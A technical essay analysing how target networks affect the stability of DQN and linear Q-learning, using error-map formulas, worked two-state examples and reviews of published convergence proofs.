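Removing the target network from a one-step DQN agent lowers its score by roughly a quarter in a typical Atari game and by far more in some games. The effect on the agent's value estimates is larger and supported by much better data, but large errors in those estimates do not reliably lead to bad play.

I wouldn't assume the benefit carries over to agents that use long returns, or to easy tasks with a well-chosen step size.

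The best Atari configuration in the 2018 experiments had no target network, and adding one hurt performance in the small control tasks. Removing the target network rarely made training collapse. The 2015 agents without one still learned to play, and none of the 2018 runs diverged outright. In these experiments, a target network mostly made value estimates more reliable and, on harder tasks with one-step targets, improved scores, but it slowed learning wherever Q-learning was already stable.

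## How does holding the target still change the way errors grow or shrink?

For a linear value function and a fixed policy, one short formula accounts for both effects seen in the experiments, showing how a target network can stabilise unstable learning and how it delays learning that was already stable. The formula gives the error in the weights at the end of a target period from the error at the start. It covers only the average update, so it leaves out sampling noise. It also omits the max in Q-learning's target.

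### The error over one target period

Let φ be the feature vector of the state-action pair being updated, and φ′ the feature vector of the pair that follows it under the policy. The estimated value is the weighted sum φ·θ. Averages over the training data give three quantities:

- Σ, the feature covariance matrix, is the average of φφᵀ. It records how strongly the features overlap.
- C is the average of φφ′ᵀ, and it links each pair's features to those of its successor.
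- b is the average of φ times the reward.

While the target weights stay at θ⁻, the average update of the online weights is

θ ← θ + α(b + γCθ⁻ − Σθ)

This is gradient descent on an ordinary least-squares problem, and θ stops changing when Σθ = b + γCθ⁻. If the features are linearly independent, Σ has an inverse and the solution is θ = Σ⁻¹b + Fθ⁻, where F = γΣ⁻¹C. Fitted Q-iteration moves straight to this solution in every round, so each round multiplies its error by F.

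Now let θ∗ be the solution of the projected Bellman equation, and let e = θ − θ∗ and e⁻ = θ⁻ − θ∗ be the errors of the two sets of weights. The regression solution for the current target has the error Fe⁻. Each update multiplies the remaining distance to that solution by the same matrix:

e − Fe⁻ ← (I − αΣ)(e − Fe⁻)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. At the start of a period the online and target weights are equal, so e = e⁻ and the distance to cover is (I − F)e⁻. After m updates the distance is (I − αΣ)ᵐ(I − F)e⁻, and the error at the next copy is therefore Eₘe⁻, with

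Eₘ = F + (I − αΣ)ᵐ(I − F)

Lee derives the same formula for Q-learning, with a separate F for each policy that the max can select.

Setting m = 1 gives E₁ = I − αΣ + αΣF = I − α(Σ − γC), which is the error matrix of TD learning. If the step size is small enough, the second term of Eₘ vanishes as m grows, so Eₘ approaches F and the algorithm approaches fitted Q-iteration. Along a direction in which Σ has the eigenvalue λ, each update multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − αλ, so the distance shrinks only if αλ is between 0 and 2. For this to hold in every direction, α must be less than 2/λmax(Σ), where λmax(Σ) is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. With a larger step size, the regression overshoots by more at every update, and a longer period makes the error larger.

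If the step size meets this condition, the weights that Eₘ leaves unchanged are exactly the solutions of the projected Bellman equation, whatever the period m. A target network therefore cannot make a linear learner's final estimates more accurate. It can only change whether the learner reaches them and how fast.

TD learning and fitted Q-iteration can still behave in opposite ways on the same problem. Lee points out that one TD update moves the weights by αΣ times the gap between their current values and fitted Q-iteration's next answer. The two methods take the same step only if αΣ = I. Otherwise TD learning closes the gap faster in some directions than in others, which can make it diverge.

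### Two states and two features

State A always leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The feature vectors are (1, 0) for A and (2, 1) for B, both states appear equally often in the data, and γ = 0.9. This example adds a second feature, active only in B, to the one-weight example and restores the missing transition to the data. The two weights can represent any pair of values, so neither limited capacity nor missing data can explain a failure.

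With matrices written row by row, and a semicolon between the rows, the averages are

Σ = ½[1, 0; 0, 0] + ½[4, 2; 2, 1] = [2.5, 1; 1, 0.5]

C = ½[2, 1; 0, 0] + ½[4, 2; 2, 1] = [3, 1.5; 1, 0.5]

For TD learning, the matrix that matters is Σ − γC = [−0.2, −0.35; 0.1, 0.05]. Its trace is −0.15 and its determinant is 0.025, so its eigenvalues are −0.075 ± 0.139i. The eigenvalues of E₁ are then 1 + 0.075α ± 0.139αi, and the square of their absolute value is

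1 + 0.15α + 0.025α²

This is above 1 for every positive α, so TD learning diverges at every step size. The imaginary part makes the weights spiral outwards instead of growing in a straight line.

For fitted Q-iteration, the inverse of Σ is [2, −4; −4, 10], and

F = 0.9 × Σ⁻¹C = [1.8, 0.9; −1.8, −0.9]

The matrix F has trace 0.9 and determinant 0, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 0.9. Fitted Q-iteration therefore converges, and in the long run each round removes 10% of the error. The large entries in F are harmless because they cancel when F is applied repeatedly.

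The eigenvalues of Σ are 2.914 and 0.086, so the frozen regression converges for step sizes below 2/2.914, or about 0.69. At α = 0.1 this holds comfortably. For m = 10 the calculation runs:

(I − 0.1Σ)¹⁰ = [0.75, −0.1; −0.1, 0.95]¹⁰ ≈ [0.162, −0.313; −0.313, 0.788]

E₁₀ = F + (I − 0.1Σ)¹⁰(I − F) ≈ [1.107, 0.160; −0.132, 0.879]

The determinant of E₁₀ is 0.9937. Its eigenvalues are a complex pair, so their common absolute value is the square root of the determinant, 0.9968. This is the spectral radius, and because it is below 1 the weights converge from every start. The same calculation for other periods gives:

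| Target period m | Spectral radius of Eₘ | Equivalent factor per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD learning) | 1.0076 | 1.0076 |
| 2 | 1.0117 | 1.0058 |
| 5 | 1.0121 | 1.0024 |
| 9 | 1.0006 | 1.0001 |
| 10 | 0.9968 | 0.9997 |
| 20 | 0.9562 | 0.9978 |
| 50 | 0.8403 | 0.9965 |
| 100 | 0.8792 | 0.9987 |
| 500 | 0.8997 | 0.9998 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 0.9000 | – |

The periodic update diverges for every m up to 9 and converges for every m from 10 upwards. A longer period contains more updates, so the last column shows the m-th root of the radius, which measures growth per update and can be compared across periods. This growth slows steadily as m rises from 1 to 9, although growth per period is larger at m = 5 than at m = 1.

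Neither column changes in only one direction. A period of 50 does better than fitted Q-iteration even per period. At m = 500 the weights still converge, but each update contributes very little, because by then the online weights have almost finished fitting an outdated target. Lee warns that, in general, an intermediate period can be unstable even if both m = 1 and very large m are stable, and can be stable even if both are unstable.

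### How a longer regression undoes the overlap

The feature vectors of A and B overlap, which means that training on one state also moves the estimate of the other. The size of this effect is the dot product of the two vectors. It is 1 for A with itself, 2 for A with B and 5 for B with itself. If δ_A and δ_B are the gaps between target and prediction in the two states, one average update at α = 0.1 changes the estimates by

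A: 0.05 × (δ_A + 2δ_B)  B: 0.05 × (2δ_A + 5δ_B)

An error in A therefore moves the estimate of B twice as far as the estimate of A.

With starting weights of (1, 0), the estimates are 1 for A and 2 for B. Both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the estimate of A should rise by 0.8 and that of B should fall by 0.2. But after one update, the estimates are 1.02 for A and 2.03 for B. The estimate of B has moved the wrong way because the large error in A pulled it up by more than its own error pulled it down.

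TD learning now recomputes the target from the new estimate of B and gets 1.827. Because the target has moved with the mistaken estimate, A's error is larger than it would have been with a fixed target. After 100 updates the estimates are 2.28 and 3.06, further from zero than when training began.

If the target stays at 1.8, the estimate of B also rises at first, to a peak of 2.084 after eight updates, but this rise does not change the target. B's error grows as its estimate moves away from 1.8, while A's error shrinks. Eventually B's error outweighs the effect of A's error, and the estimate of B falls, dropping below 2 after 52 updates. After 100 updates the estimates of A and B are 1.48 and 1.93. If the regression runs to convergence, both reach 1.8, the value one Bellman backup would give in a table.

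The timing depends on the two eigenvalues of Σ. Each update closes 29% of the distance to the regression solution along one direction in weight space, roughly (0.92, 0.38), but only 0.9% along the perpendicular direction. Moving in the fast direction changes B's estimate 2.4 times as much as A's, and in the same sense, so it raises the target faster than the prediction, as in the one-weight example. Moving in the slow direction brings the two estimates apart or together, and the learner needs this movement to raise A's estimate while lowering B's. TD learning updates the target after every step, when the weights have moved mostly in the fast direction. A longer period between target updates gives the weights time to move in the slow direction too.

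The period doesn't have to be long enough to complete the regression. At m = 10, the regression has covered 97% of the distance in the fast direction but only 8% in the slow one, and after the first period B is 2.083, above its starting value. The weights still converge. They follow a spiral that shrinks slightly over each full turn, although an individual estimate increases in some periods.

A longer period can also make up for a smaller step size. When α is very small, Eₘ is approximately I − mα(Σ − γC), which is TD learning with a step m times as large. The correction appears only once mα is large enough for the fast direction to settle. At α = 0.01, the shortest period that works in this example is 89 instead of 10. This is also why target networks with a fixed period cannot stabilise TD learning if the step size shrinks towards zero, as Fellows and colleagues found in a more general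 setting.

When features do not overlap, a frozen target has no instability to correct, and the delay that stopped B from raising its own target in the overlapping case only slows learning. If the feature vectors of A and B were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the value function would be a table. Lee analyses the tabular case in which every entry is updated at each step, and shows that for step sizes up to 1 the spectral radius is γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᵐ. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 this is 0.99 at m = 1 and 0.935 at m = 10. Both are stable, but ten ordinary TD updates would multiply the error by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, compared with 0.935 for ten updates towards a frozen target.

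### The target network as a preconditioner

All of these methods look for weights that solve one system of linear equations, (Σ − γC)θ = b. They differ in how they use the remaining error, b − (Σ − γC)θ, which is zero at the solution. Each method multiplies it by some matrix M and adds the result to the weights:

θ ← θ + M[b − (Σ − γC)θ]

Numerical analysts call M a preconditioner. An invertible M does not change the solution, but it can determine whether the iteration converges and how quickly. *Preconditioned Temporal Difference Learning* (2007) already used the term in reinforcement learning, and it requires a preconditioner to be invertible and to take little computation to construct and apply.

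As Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show, the choice of M is the only difference between the three algorithms when the features are linearly independent:

- TD learning uses M = αI, the same step size in every direction.
- Fitted Q-iteration uses M = Σ⁻¹, which adapts the step to the features and the data.
- A target network with period m uses M = α[I + (I − αΣ) + … + (I − αΣ)ᵐ⁻¹], which equals αI at m = 1 and approaches Σ⁻¹ as m grows.

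In the two-state example, M amounts to one step size for the fast direction and another for the slow one:

| Method, with α = 0.1 | Step in the fast direction | Step in the slow direction |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Target period 10 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Target period 100 | 0.34 | 6.7 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 0.34 | 11.7 |

Holding the target fixed for longer increases the effective step mainly in directions where Σ has small eigenvalues. No single value of the step size α can do that, which is why tuning α could not make TD learning stable in this example. Repeated gradient updates on a frozen target approximate the effect of multiplying by Σ's inverse, without storing Σ or computing the inverse. This saves a lot of memory, since Σ would have a trillion entries for a linear learner with a million weights.

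Wu and colleagues use this to show that changing the preconditioner can help or hurt stability, depending on the problem. This corrects a common picture in which TD learning makes one update towards each target, fitted Q-iteration makes infinitely many, and more updates always mean more stability. They also show that TD learning is guaranteed to converge for a small enough step size if the feature vectors of different state-action pairs are orthogonal (their dot products are zero). Linear independence is not enough, since TD learning diverges with the independent vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1).

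They also prove that, when the linear system has a unique solution, fitted Q-iteration converges if and only if, for every step size below 2/λmax(Σ), training converges at all sufficiently long periods. Their guarantee from TD learning is weaker. If TD learning is stable, every finite period has a range of small step sizes that works, but that range can shrink to nothing as the period grows. On some problems, TD learning converges but fitted Q-iteration diverges.

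A neural network has no fixed features, but the gradient of its output with respect to the weights plays a similar role. When two state-action pairs have overlapping gradients, training on either one changes the estimates for both. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) multiplies the errors by the inverse of a matrix of gradient overlaps, so that each estimate moves approximately towards its own target. The resulting algorithm has no target network, and the paper hypothesises that the correction makes one unnecessary. This fits the linear analysis, since the correction and a target network both counteract the same overlap. But the argument holds only to first order, for weight changes small enough that the gradients barely change.

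### Soft updates

A soft update never leaves the target completely still, so the formula for Eₘ does not apply to it. But when τ is small, the target moves so slowly that the online weights have time to settle near the regression solution for the current target, whose error is Fe⁻. Substituting this into the soft update gives

e⁻ ← (1 − τ)e⁻ + τFe⁻ = [I − τ(I − F)]e⁻

This is fitted Q-iteration in which each round moves only a fraction τ of the way to the new fit, the same damping that Fu and colleagues applied in their small environments. In the two-state example, F has eigenvalues 0 and 0.9, so the approximation gives factors of 1 − τ and 1 − 0.1τ, both below 1.

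The exact calculation follows the online and target weights together, four numbers in all. At α = 0.1 it gives these spectral radii when the target update follows the online update, as in DDPG:

| τ | Exact spectral radius per update | Damped fitted Q-iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD learning) | 1.0076 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.9991 | 0.9900 |
| 0.01 | 0.9987 | 0.9990 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

The soft update converges for τ below about 0.138 and diverges above it. At that threshold, the weights averaged into the target are six or seven updates old on average, close to the average age of about five under the shortest hard-update period that converges. At τ = 0.1 the approximation is poor because the online weights have not settled, but by τ = 0.001 the two columns agree to four decimal places.

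Lee proves this limit for linear Q-learning. The proof replaces the target error with a slightly shifted version, which follows damped fitted Q-iteration up to a term of order τ². It shows that if fitted Q-iteration is stable under any switching between policies, and α is below 2/λmax(Σ), then learning is stable for all sufficiently small positive τ. τ = 0 is excluded because a target that never moves can't learn.

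When the policy is fixed, averaging is also stable under a slightly weaker condition on F than full fitted Q-iteration. If F has an eigenvalue of −1.5, fitted Q-iteration diverges, but the damped factor is 1 − 2.5τ, which is stable for small τ. Both methods diverge if F has an eigenvalue above 1, such as the 1.8 in the one-weight example.

The order of the two updates matters when τ = 1. Updating the target before the online weights leaves it one update behind, so the method does not reproduce TD learning. For small τ, Lee proves the same convergence result for both orders.

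Lee (2026), in *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning*, also makes the hard update continuous by averaging the maps for all periods, giving period m the weight (1 − ω)ωᵐ⁻¹. Setting ω to 0 gives one-step Q-learning, and moving ω towards 1 approaches fitted Q-iteration with a linear function. For the fixed policy of the two-state example, the averaged map converges once ω reaches about 0.86, a mean period of roughly seven. Keeping targets old enough on average is therefore sufficient for convergence in this example, even without copying at regular intervals.

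### Baird's star with a target network

Fellows and colleagues tested the effect on Baird's star by varying only the target period. They used α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 and ran each setting with five random seeds. The weights diverged at a period of 1 and, more slowly, at periods of 5 and 10. They converged at periods of 500 and above.

The error map accounts for this pattern. The star has eight weights and only seven states, so Σ has no inverse, but the same derivation works for the seven estimates instead of the weights. The instability involves only two numbers, the average estimate of the outer states and the estimate of the central state. If their errors are δ_o and δ_c, one average update changes them by

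outer: α(10δ_o + 2δ_c)/7  central: α(12δ_o + 5δ_c)/7

An error in the outer states moves the central estimate 1.2 times as far as it moves the outer states' own estimates. Since every target depends on the central estimate, this produces the same loop as before. The matrix in these two lines has eigenvalues of 13/7 and 2/7, so at α = 0.01 each update closes 1.9% of the regression gap along the first eigenvector and 0.3% along the second.

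From these numbers, the largest error should grow in the long run by 0.24% per update at m = 1, by 0.22% at m = 5 and by 0.19% at m = 10. This matches the slower divergence that Fellows and colleagues saw. By this calculation, divergence changes to convergence at m = 77, between the periods of 10 and 500 that they report. The calculation ignores sampling noise, so I would treat 77 as approximate for an agent that learns from individual transitions.

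Fellows and colleagues describe the periodic update as a mixture of TD learning and fitted updates, in which the share of TD learning shrinks with each additional step against the same target. The error can still shrink slowly. In the star example with γ = 0.99, even solving the regression exactly removes only 1% of the slowest part of the error per round. With a period of 500 updates, that part shrinks by about 1.1% per copy, so it takes about 61 copies, or 30,500 updates, to halve.

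## When does a target network fail to stabilise learning?

A long target period makes learning behave like fitted Q-iteration, so it also diverges wherever fitted Q-iteration does. The simplest case is the one-weight example, whose data contain only the step from a state with the feature 1 to a next state with the feature 2. There Σ = 1 and C = 2, so F = 1.8 at γ = 0.9. With α = 0.1, each target period multiplies the weight by

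Eₘ = 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.9ᵐ

At m = 1 the factor is 1.08, the growth rate of TD learning. It is above 1 for every m and approaches 1.8 as the period gets longer.

| Target period m | Factor per copy | Growth over 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD learning) | 1.08 | 2,200-fold |
| 10 | 1.52 | 66-fold |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.8-fold |

The target network slows the divergence but does not prevent it. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and is copied to the target network every 100 updates. The frozen target is 1.8, and the first 100 updates bring the weight almost exactly to that value. Copying the weight then raises the target to 3.24, and the next 100 updates bring the weight to 3.24. Someone running a short experiment could mistake this for stability, but after 10,000 updates the weight has grown by a factor of more than 10²⁵.

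The sign of a determinant identifies this kind of failure in larger problems. If Σ − γC has a negative determinant, learning diverges at every target period, as long as the step size is below 2/λmax(Σ). The reason is that

I − Eₘ = [I − (I − αΣ)ᵐ](I − F)

The bracket always has a positive determinant, and the determinant of I − F has the same sign as that of Σ − γC. If Σ − γC has a negative determinant, Eₘ must have a real eigenvalue above 1. The same argument shows that no soft update can stabilise learning in that case. In the one-weight example, Σ − γC is −0.8. In the two-feature example that a period of 10 stabilised, the determinant was 0.025, but a positive determinant does not guarantee that a target network will stabilise learning.

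### When a longer period causes the divergence

Now give the next state the feature −2 instead of 2, and set γ = 0.75. F becomes −1.5, and at α = 0.1 the factor per copy is

Eₘ = −1.5 + 2.5 × 0.9ᵐ

| Target period m | Factor per copy |
|---|---|
| 1 (TD learning) | 0.750 |
| 5 | −0.024 |
| 10 | −0.628 |
| 15 | −0.985 |
| 16 | −1.037 |
| 100 | −1.500 |

Learning converges for every target network update period up to 15 and diverges from 16 onwards. TD learning works well here because the target moves. With a weight of 1 the target is −1.5, and one update lowers the weight to 0.75, which moves the target to −1.125. The prediction and target approach each other and the correct value of zero.

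A frozen target removes this correction. After 16 updates towards −1.5, the weight has passed zero and reached −1.037. Copying the weight then moves the target to 1.555, and the next 16 updates take the weight to 1.075. The error changes sign and grows from one copy to the next.

A short delay is still useful in this example. Five updates towards one frozen target remove almost 98% of the error, while five TD updates remove 76%. The period becomes harmful only when it is long enough for the regression to go too far past zero.

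Soft updates converge here at α = 0.1 for every 0 < τ ≤ 1. With τ = 0.001, the target's weights are about 1,000 updates old on average, compared with about eight for the hard update that diverges at m = 16, so the target's age does not cause this divergence. The hard update copies the whole overshoot into the target at once, whereas the soft update adds a small part of it at a time.

A smaller step size also fixes the problem, because the regression then moves less in each period. Learning converges when (1 − α)ᵐ is above 0.2, which allows step sizes up to 0.8 at m = 1, 0.016 at m = 100 and 0.0016 at m = 1,000. Wu and colleagues describe this shrinking range of safe step sizes. Here the range is roughly proportional to 1/m, so no step size is safe for all periods.

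In the two-feature example, a smaller step size had the opposite effect because it required a longer period. An agent that diverges with a target network may therefore need a smaller or larger step size, depending on the kind of failure.

### TD learning and fitted Q-iteration can disagree

The two-feature and sign-reversed examples can be combined into one problem. Each part has its own features and half of the data, both use γ = 0.9, and the feature −2 becomes −5/3 so that F stays at −1.5. Setting α = 0.2 compensates for each part receiving only half the updates. The two-feature part then needs a period of at least 10 to converge, and the sign-reversed part needs a period of at most 15. Learning on the combined problem therefore converges for periods from 10 to 15, although TD learning and fitted Q-iteration both diverge on it. Lee points out that such a case is possible but gives no example.

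Wu and colleagues constructed two problems in which either TD learning or fitted Q-iteration fails, but not both. Each has three state-action pairs, two linearly independent features and γ = 0.8, and the data cover all three pairs. In the first, Σ − γC has eigenvalues 0.094 and 0.010. Both are positive, so TD learning converges for small enough step sizes. But F has an eigenvalue of −1.011, so fitted Q-iteration diverges, and its errors change sign and grow by about 1% each round.

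In this first example, a target network causes divergence only when the period is longer than roughly 1,260/α updates, or about 12,600 at α = 0.1. The example is therefore weak evidence that target networks often do harm in practice.

In the second problem, the eigenvalues of Σ − γC are −0.00056 ± 0.025i. Their real part is negative, so TD learning diverges at every step size, slowly and in a spiral. But the spectral radius of F is 0.946, so fitted Q-iteration converges. At α = 0.1, a target period of 4 is enough to make learning converge.

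Their theorem linking fitted Q-iteration to long periods explains these outcomes, but it does not establish how long the period must be. It also does not cover short periods, which can work when fitted Q-iteration fails.

Wu and colleagues also found conditions under which TD learning and fitted Q-iteration are either both stable or both unstable. The linear system must have a unique solution, Σ − γC must have no positive entries off its diagonal, and neither Σ⁻¹ nor F may have negative entries. The last condition rules out the sign-changing failure, because the largest eigenvalue of a matrix without negative entries is real and non-negative. Value tables satisfy all the conditions, as does the original one-weight example, where both methods diverge. The sign-reversed example does not, because its F is negative.

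### Linearly dependent features

Wu and colleagues argue that long target periods are likely to make learning more divergent when features are linearly dependent, meaning that one feature is a weighted sum of the others and different weights can give identical estimates. In this case Σ has a zero eigenvalue, and in the corresponding direction their preconditioner M equals mα, which grows without limit as the period gets longer. They conclude that slowly updated target networks can destabilise deep reinforcement learning when the learned representation is poor.

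The growth of M does not make the weights grow. M multiplies the remaining error b − (Σ − γC)θ, which is an average of feature vectors from the data, each multiplied by a number. Any direction in which Σ has a zero eigenvalue is perpendicular to all of these vectors, so the remaining error has no component in that direction. The growing part of M therefore always multiplies zero.

For example, suppose the data contain one state with features (1, 1), which leads to a state with features (0.5, 0.5), and γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. At m = 1,000, M is 100 in the direction (1, −1) and only 0.5 in the direction (1, 1). But each update changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. Each copy to the target network multiplies the error in the estimates by 0.45.

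The growing part of M could matter only if an update had a component outside the span of the sampled features. A gradient step on a linear value function always stays within that span, even if the data do not cover every state. Exact linear dependence is therefore harmless in this respect, and the component of the weights outside the span keeps its starting value.

Features that are nearly dependent can still cause trouble. Suppose two states appear equally often in the data and have the features (1, δ) and (1, −δ). They lead to states outside the data with the features (0, −0.2) and (0, 0.2), and all rewards are zero. When δ is small, the data say very little about the second weight, although the targets depend on it. At γ = 0.9 its entry in F is −0.18/δ, and at α = 0.1 the results are:

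| δ | Factor per round of fitted Q-iteration | Periods that diverge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.8 | above 1,252 |
| 0.01 | −18 | above about 11,100 |
| 0 | second weight never changes | none |

TD learning with the same step size converges in the first two cases. As the features approach exact dependence, divergence requires a longer period to appear but is much more severe. At δ = 0 the divergence disappears, because the data no longer affect the second weight.

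The first problem by Wu and colleagues is a milder case. Its Σ has eigenvalues 0.238 and 0.0042, and the instability appears only after the regression has almost converged in the direction of the smaller eigenvalue. Their warning about poor representations still holds for nearly dependent features, but the instability comes from fitting a barely determined weight too completely.

### Q-learning may have no solution to converge to

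The examples so far evaluate a fixed policy. In Q-learning, the max can select a different policy at each copy, which changes F. Learning is therefore not guaranteed to be stable even if every policy gives a stable F. As a purely numerical example, take the matrices [0, 2; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 2, 0]. Applying either one twice reduces any error to zero, but alternating between them multiplies one component of the error by 4 every two rounds.

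For this reason, Lee uses the joint spectral radius, which measures the fastest growth that any sequence of policies could produce. If it is below 1 for a given target period, learning at that period converges. If it is above 1, convergence is not guaranteed, but learning may still converge because the agent may never select the harmful sequence.

Lee also notes that the projected Bellman equation may have no solution when it contains a max. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, analyse an example from earlier work in which this happens. It has two states and two actions. The first action always leads to the first state, and the second action to the second state. The first action earns 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the second action earns twice as much in each state. Each state-action pair has one feature,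 equal to its reward, and the policy that collects the data picks both actions equally often.

For any positive weight, the second action has the higher estimate in both states. Fitting the backed-up values then gives

θ ← 1 + 1.2γθ

If γ is above 5/6, 1.2γ is above 1 and the weight grows without limit. At γ = 0.9, it goes from 0 to 1, 2.08, 3.25 and so on. When the weight is negative, the first action is greedy and each update sets the weight to 1 + 0.6γθ, which eventually makes it positive. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that Q-learning diverged both with and without a target network.

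They correctly present this as evidence that a target network alone is not enough to stabilise Q-learning. The failure comes from the projected equation, not from the choice of period. Above γ = 5/6, neither formula has a fixed point among the weights to which it applies, so the equation has no solution and any method that tries to solve it exactly would fail. At γ = 0.9, a positive weight grows at every copy, whatever the period, as long as α is below 2/λmax(Σ) = 0.32. The remedy of Chen and colleagues works by changing the equation, clipping the target network's estimates to the range of possible returns.

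Evaluating only the policy that always takes the second action gives a solution, θ = −12.5. This weight assigns every action a negative value although all rewards are positive, and at a negative weight the greedy policy switches to the first action. The only candidate solution therefore fails once the target includes the max.

The agent still acts optimally as its weight diverges, because the optimal policy is always to take the second action, and every positive weight selects that action. At γ = 0.8 the weight converges, but to 25, which gives the second action in the second state a value of 100 when its true value is 20.

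Chen and colleagues contrast this with a version of Baird's star that has as many independent features as state-action pairs. In their simulations, plain Q-learning diverged on this version, but adding a target network made it converge. With that many features, the value function can represent every backup exactly, so each round of fitted Q-iteration is an ordinary Bellman backup, which is a contraction even with the max. If the data also cover every state-action pair, the step size is below 2/λmax(Σ) and the updates use exact averages, learning converges for every sufficiently long target period.

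## What has been proved when the value function is linear?

A target network alone cannot make linear Q-learning converge on every problem, because the two-state, two-action example that Chen and colleagues analysed has no solution to converge to. Researchers have therefore proved positive results only by fixing the policy, changing the learning rule, clipping the targets, or assuming a condition on the problem that excludes such examples.

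### A fixed policy

*Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) removes the max by evaluating a fixed policy. Its algorithms keep separate online and target weights and update the target weights softly, periodically or, in a "double" version, symmetrically with the online weights. The paper proves that the soft and double versions converge in the limit and gives a finite-sample error bound for the periodic one.

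With on-policy data, the formula for Eₘ shows that the average update converges at every target period, provided α is at most 1/λmax(Σ). If it did not converge, some nonzero error x would satisfy Eₘx = μx with |μ| ≥ 1. Solving for Fx shows that F multiplies the component of x along each eigenvector of Σ by (μ − ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = (1 − αλ)ᵐ and λ is the eigenvalue. Because 0 ≤ ρ < 1 and |μ| ≥ 1, this factor is at least 1 in absolute value, so one round of fitted Q-iteration would leave the root-mean-square error in the estimates at least as large as before. But on-policy rounds multiply that error by at most γ, so no such x exists.

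### A target network that tracks something else

Carvalho, Melo and Santos (2020), in *A New Convergent Variant of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, kept the max and changed the target update. Their online weights follow the usual rule, with bootstrapped values from the target network. The target weights take small steps towards φ(φ·θ) instead of towards θ. On average φ(φ·θ) is Σθ, so when learning settles, θ⁻ = Σθ and the target weights solve

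θ⁻ = E[ φ (r + γ maxₐ′ φ(s′, a′)·θ⁻) ]

The equation lacks the factor Σ⁻¹ that appears in fitted Q-iteration. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the equation's right-hand side is a contraction. Moving θ⁻ by some distance changes each maximum by at most that distance, the discount shrinks the change, and averaging over these feature vectors cannot enlarge it. The equation therefore has a unique solution, and Carvalho and colleagues proved that both sets of weights converge when a fixed policy collects the data.

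The solution can be far from the optimal values, even when the value function is a table. If n state-action pairs appear equally often, Σ is the identity matrix divided by n, and the online estimates satisfy the Bellman equation with γ/n in place of γ. With four pairs, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.225.

Carvalho and colleagues also bounded the error, on the further assumption that Σ = σI, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and equally large. The bound contains the term

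(1 − σ)/σ × γ/(1 − γ)²

With d features, σ is at most 1/d. For 512 features and γ = 0.99, the term is at least 5 million, while rewards between 0 and 1 cannot produce a return above 100. Chen and colleagues point out that the bound improves on setting every estimate to zero only if γ is below σ, and hence below 1/d.

### A ridge penalty and a slower target

Zhang and colleagues stayed closer to the usual soft update. In their Q-learning algorithm, the online weights pay a ridge penalty, which pulls them towards zero in proportion to their size:

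θ ← θ + αₜ(δφ − ηθ)

Here δ is the usual error, with the bootstrapped value taken from the target network, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The target weights follow

θ⁻ ← P₁[ θ⁻ + βₜ(P₂[θ] − θ⁻) ]

The projection P₁ shortens any vector longer than R₁ to length R₁, and P₂ does the same with a slightly smaller radius R₂. If the radii are large, the projections rarely change anything, so the rule is usually an ordinary soft update.

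Both step sizes shrink over time, and the target's must shrink faster. For example, an online step size of αₜ = t^(−0.6) and a target step size of βₜ = 1/t meet the conditions. After a million updates, the online step size is about 250 times the target step size. A fixed target period doesn't provide this growing ratio when the online step size goes to zero, and Fellows and colleagues found that target networks stop helping in that case.

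The proof first shows that the online weights end up tracking the ridge-regression solution for the current target, because the target slows down relative to the online network. Second, the ridge penalty η limits how far that solution can move. For each singular value σ of the features, weighted by how often each state-action pair appears in the data, the regression multiplies the corresponding part of a change in the targets by σ/(σ² + η), which is at most 1/(2√η). If the features are small enough, moving the target weights therefore moves the regression solution by a smaller distance. Third, the target weights follow a differential equation in which their velocity is the regression solution minus their current value, and this contraction makes their distance to the unique solution fall steadily.

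The proof needs P₂ because, with P₁ alone, the target weights could keep hitting the edge of the larger ball, and the analysis could not determine where they end up. P₂ returns a point strictly inside that ball, so the update at the edge always points inwards.

Under these conditions the weights converge with probability 1 to the only solution inside the ball of

(Σ − γC + ηI)θ = b

where Σ, C and b depend on θ through the data-collecting policy and the greedy policy. The theorem gives no rate. It does allow the policy that collects the data to change with the target network's estimates, as in DQN, provided it changes smoothly and keeps visiting every state-action pair. Earlier analyses mostly assumed a fixed policy, often one close to the greedy policy.

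The theorem's weak point is its limit on feature size, which gets stricter as R₁ grows. Zhang and colleagues removed this dependence in a variant that follows the gradient of a regularised error, but the variant needs a smoothed greedy policy and a third set of weights. They also proved a version for average reward per step instead of discounted returns.

In experiments on Baird's star with constant step sizes and no projections, the algorithms with a target network converged even without the penalty (η = 0). Without a target network, the algorithms diverged even with a mild penalty. So the penalty was needed for the proof but not for convergence on this problem. The paper leaves open how small η can be in general, though it cannot always be zero, as the example with no solution shows.

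### Does a ridge penalty lower the discount factor?

Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty achieves convergence by solving a different problem, one with a much smaller discount factor. In a table whose N state-action pairs appear equally often, the regularised equation becomes

Q(s, a) = [ r + γ E maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ] / (1 + ηN)

The penalty scales down both the reward and the discount factor. Scaling every reward by the same factor does not change the best policy, but changing the discount factor can. With 100 pairs and γ = 0.99, a penalty of η = 0.01 gives an effective discount factor of 0.495. Even η = 0.0001 gives 0.98, which halves the horizon from about 100 steps to about 50.

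If some pairs appear more often than others, the divisor for each pair is 1 + η/d(s, a), where d(s, a) is the pair's share of the data. At η = 0.0001, a pair with 10% of the data has an effective discount of 0.989, and a pair with 0.1% has 0.9. Rewards also shrink by different factors for these pairs, so in this case the penalty does more than change the discount.

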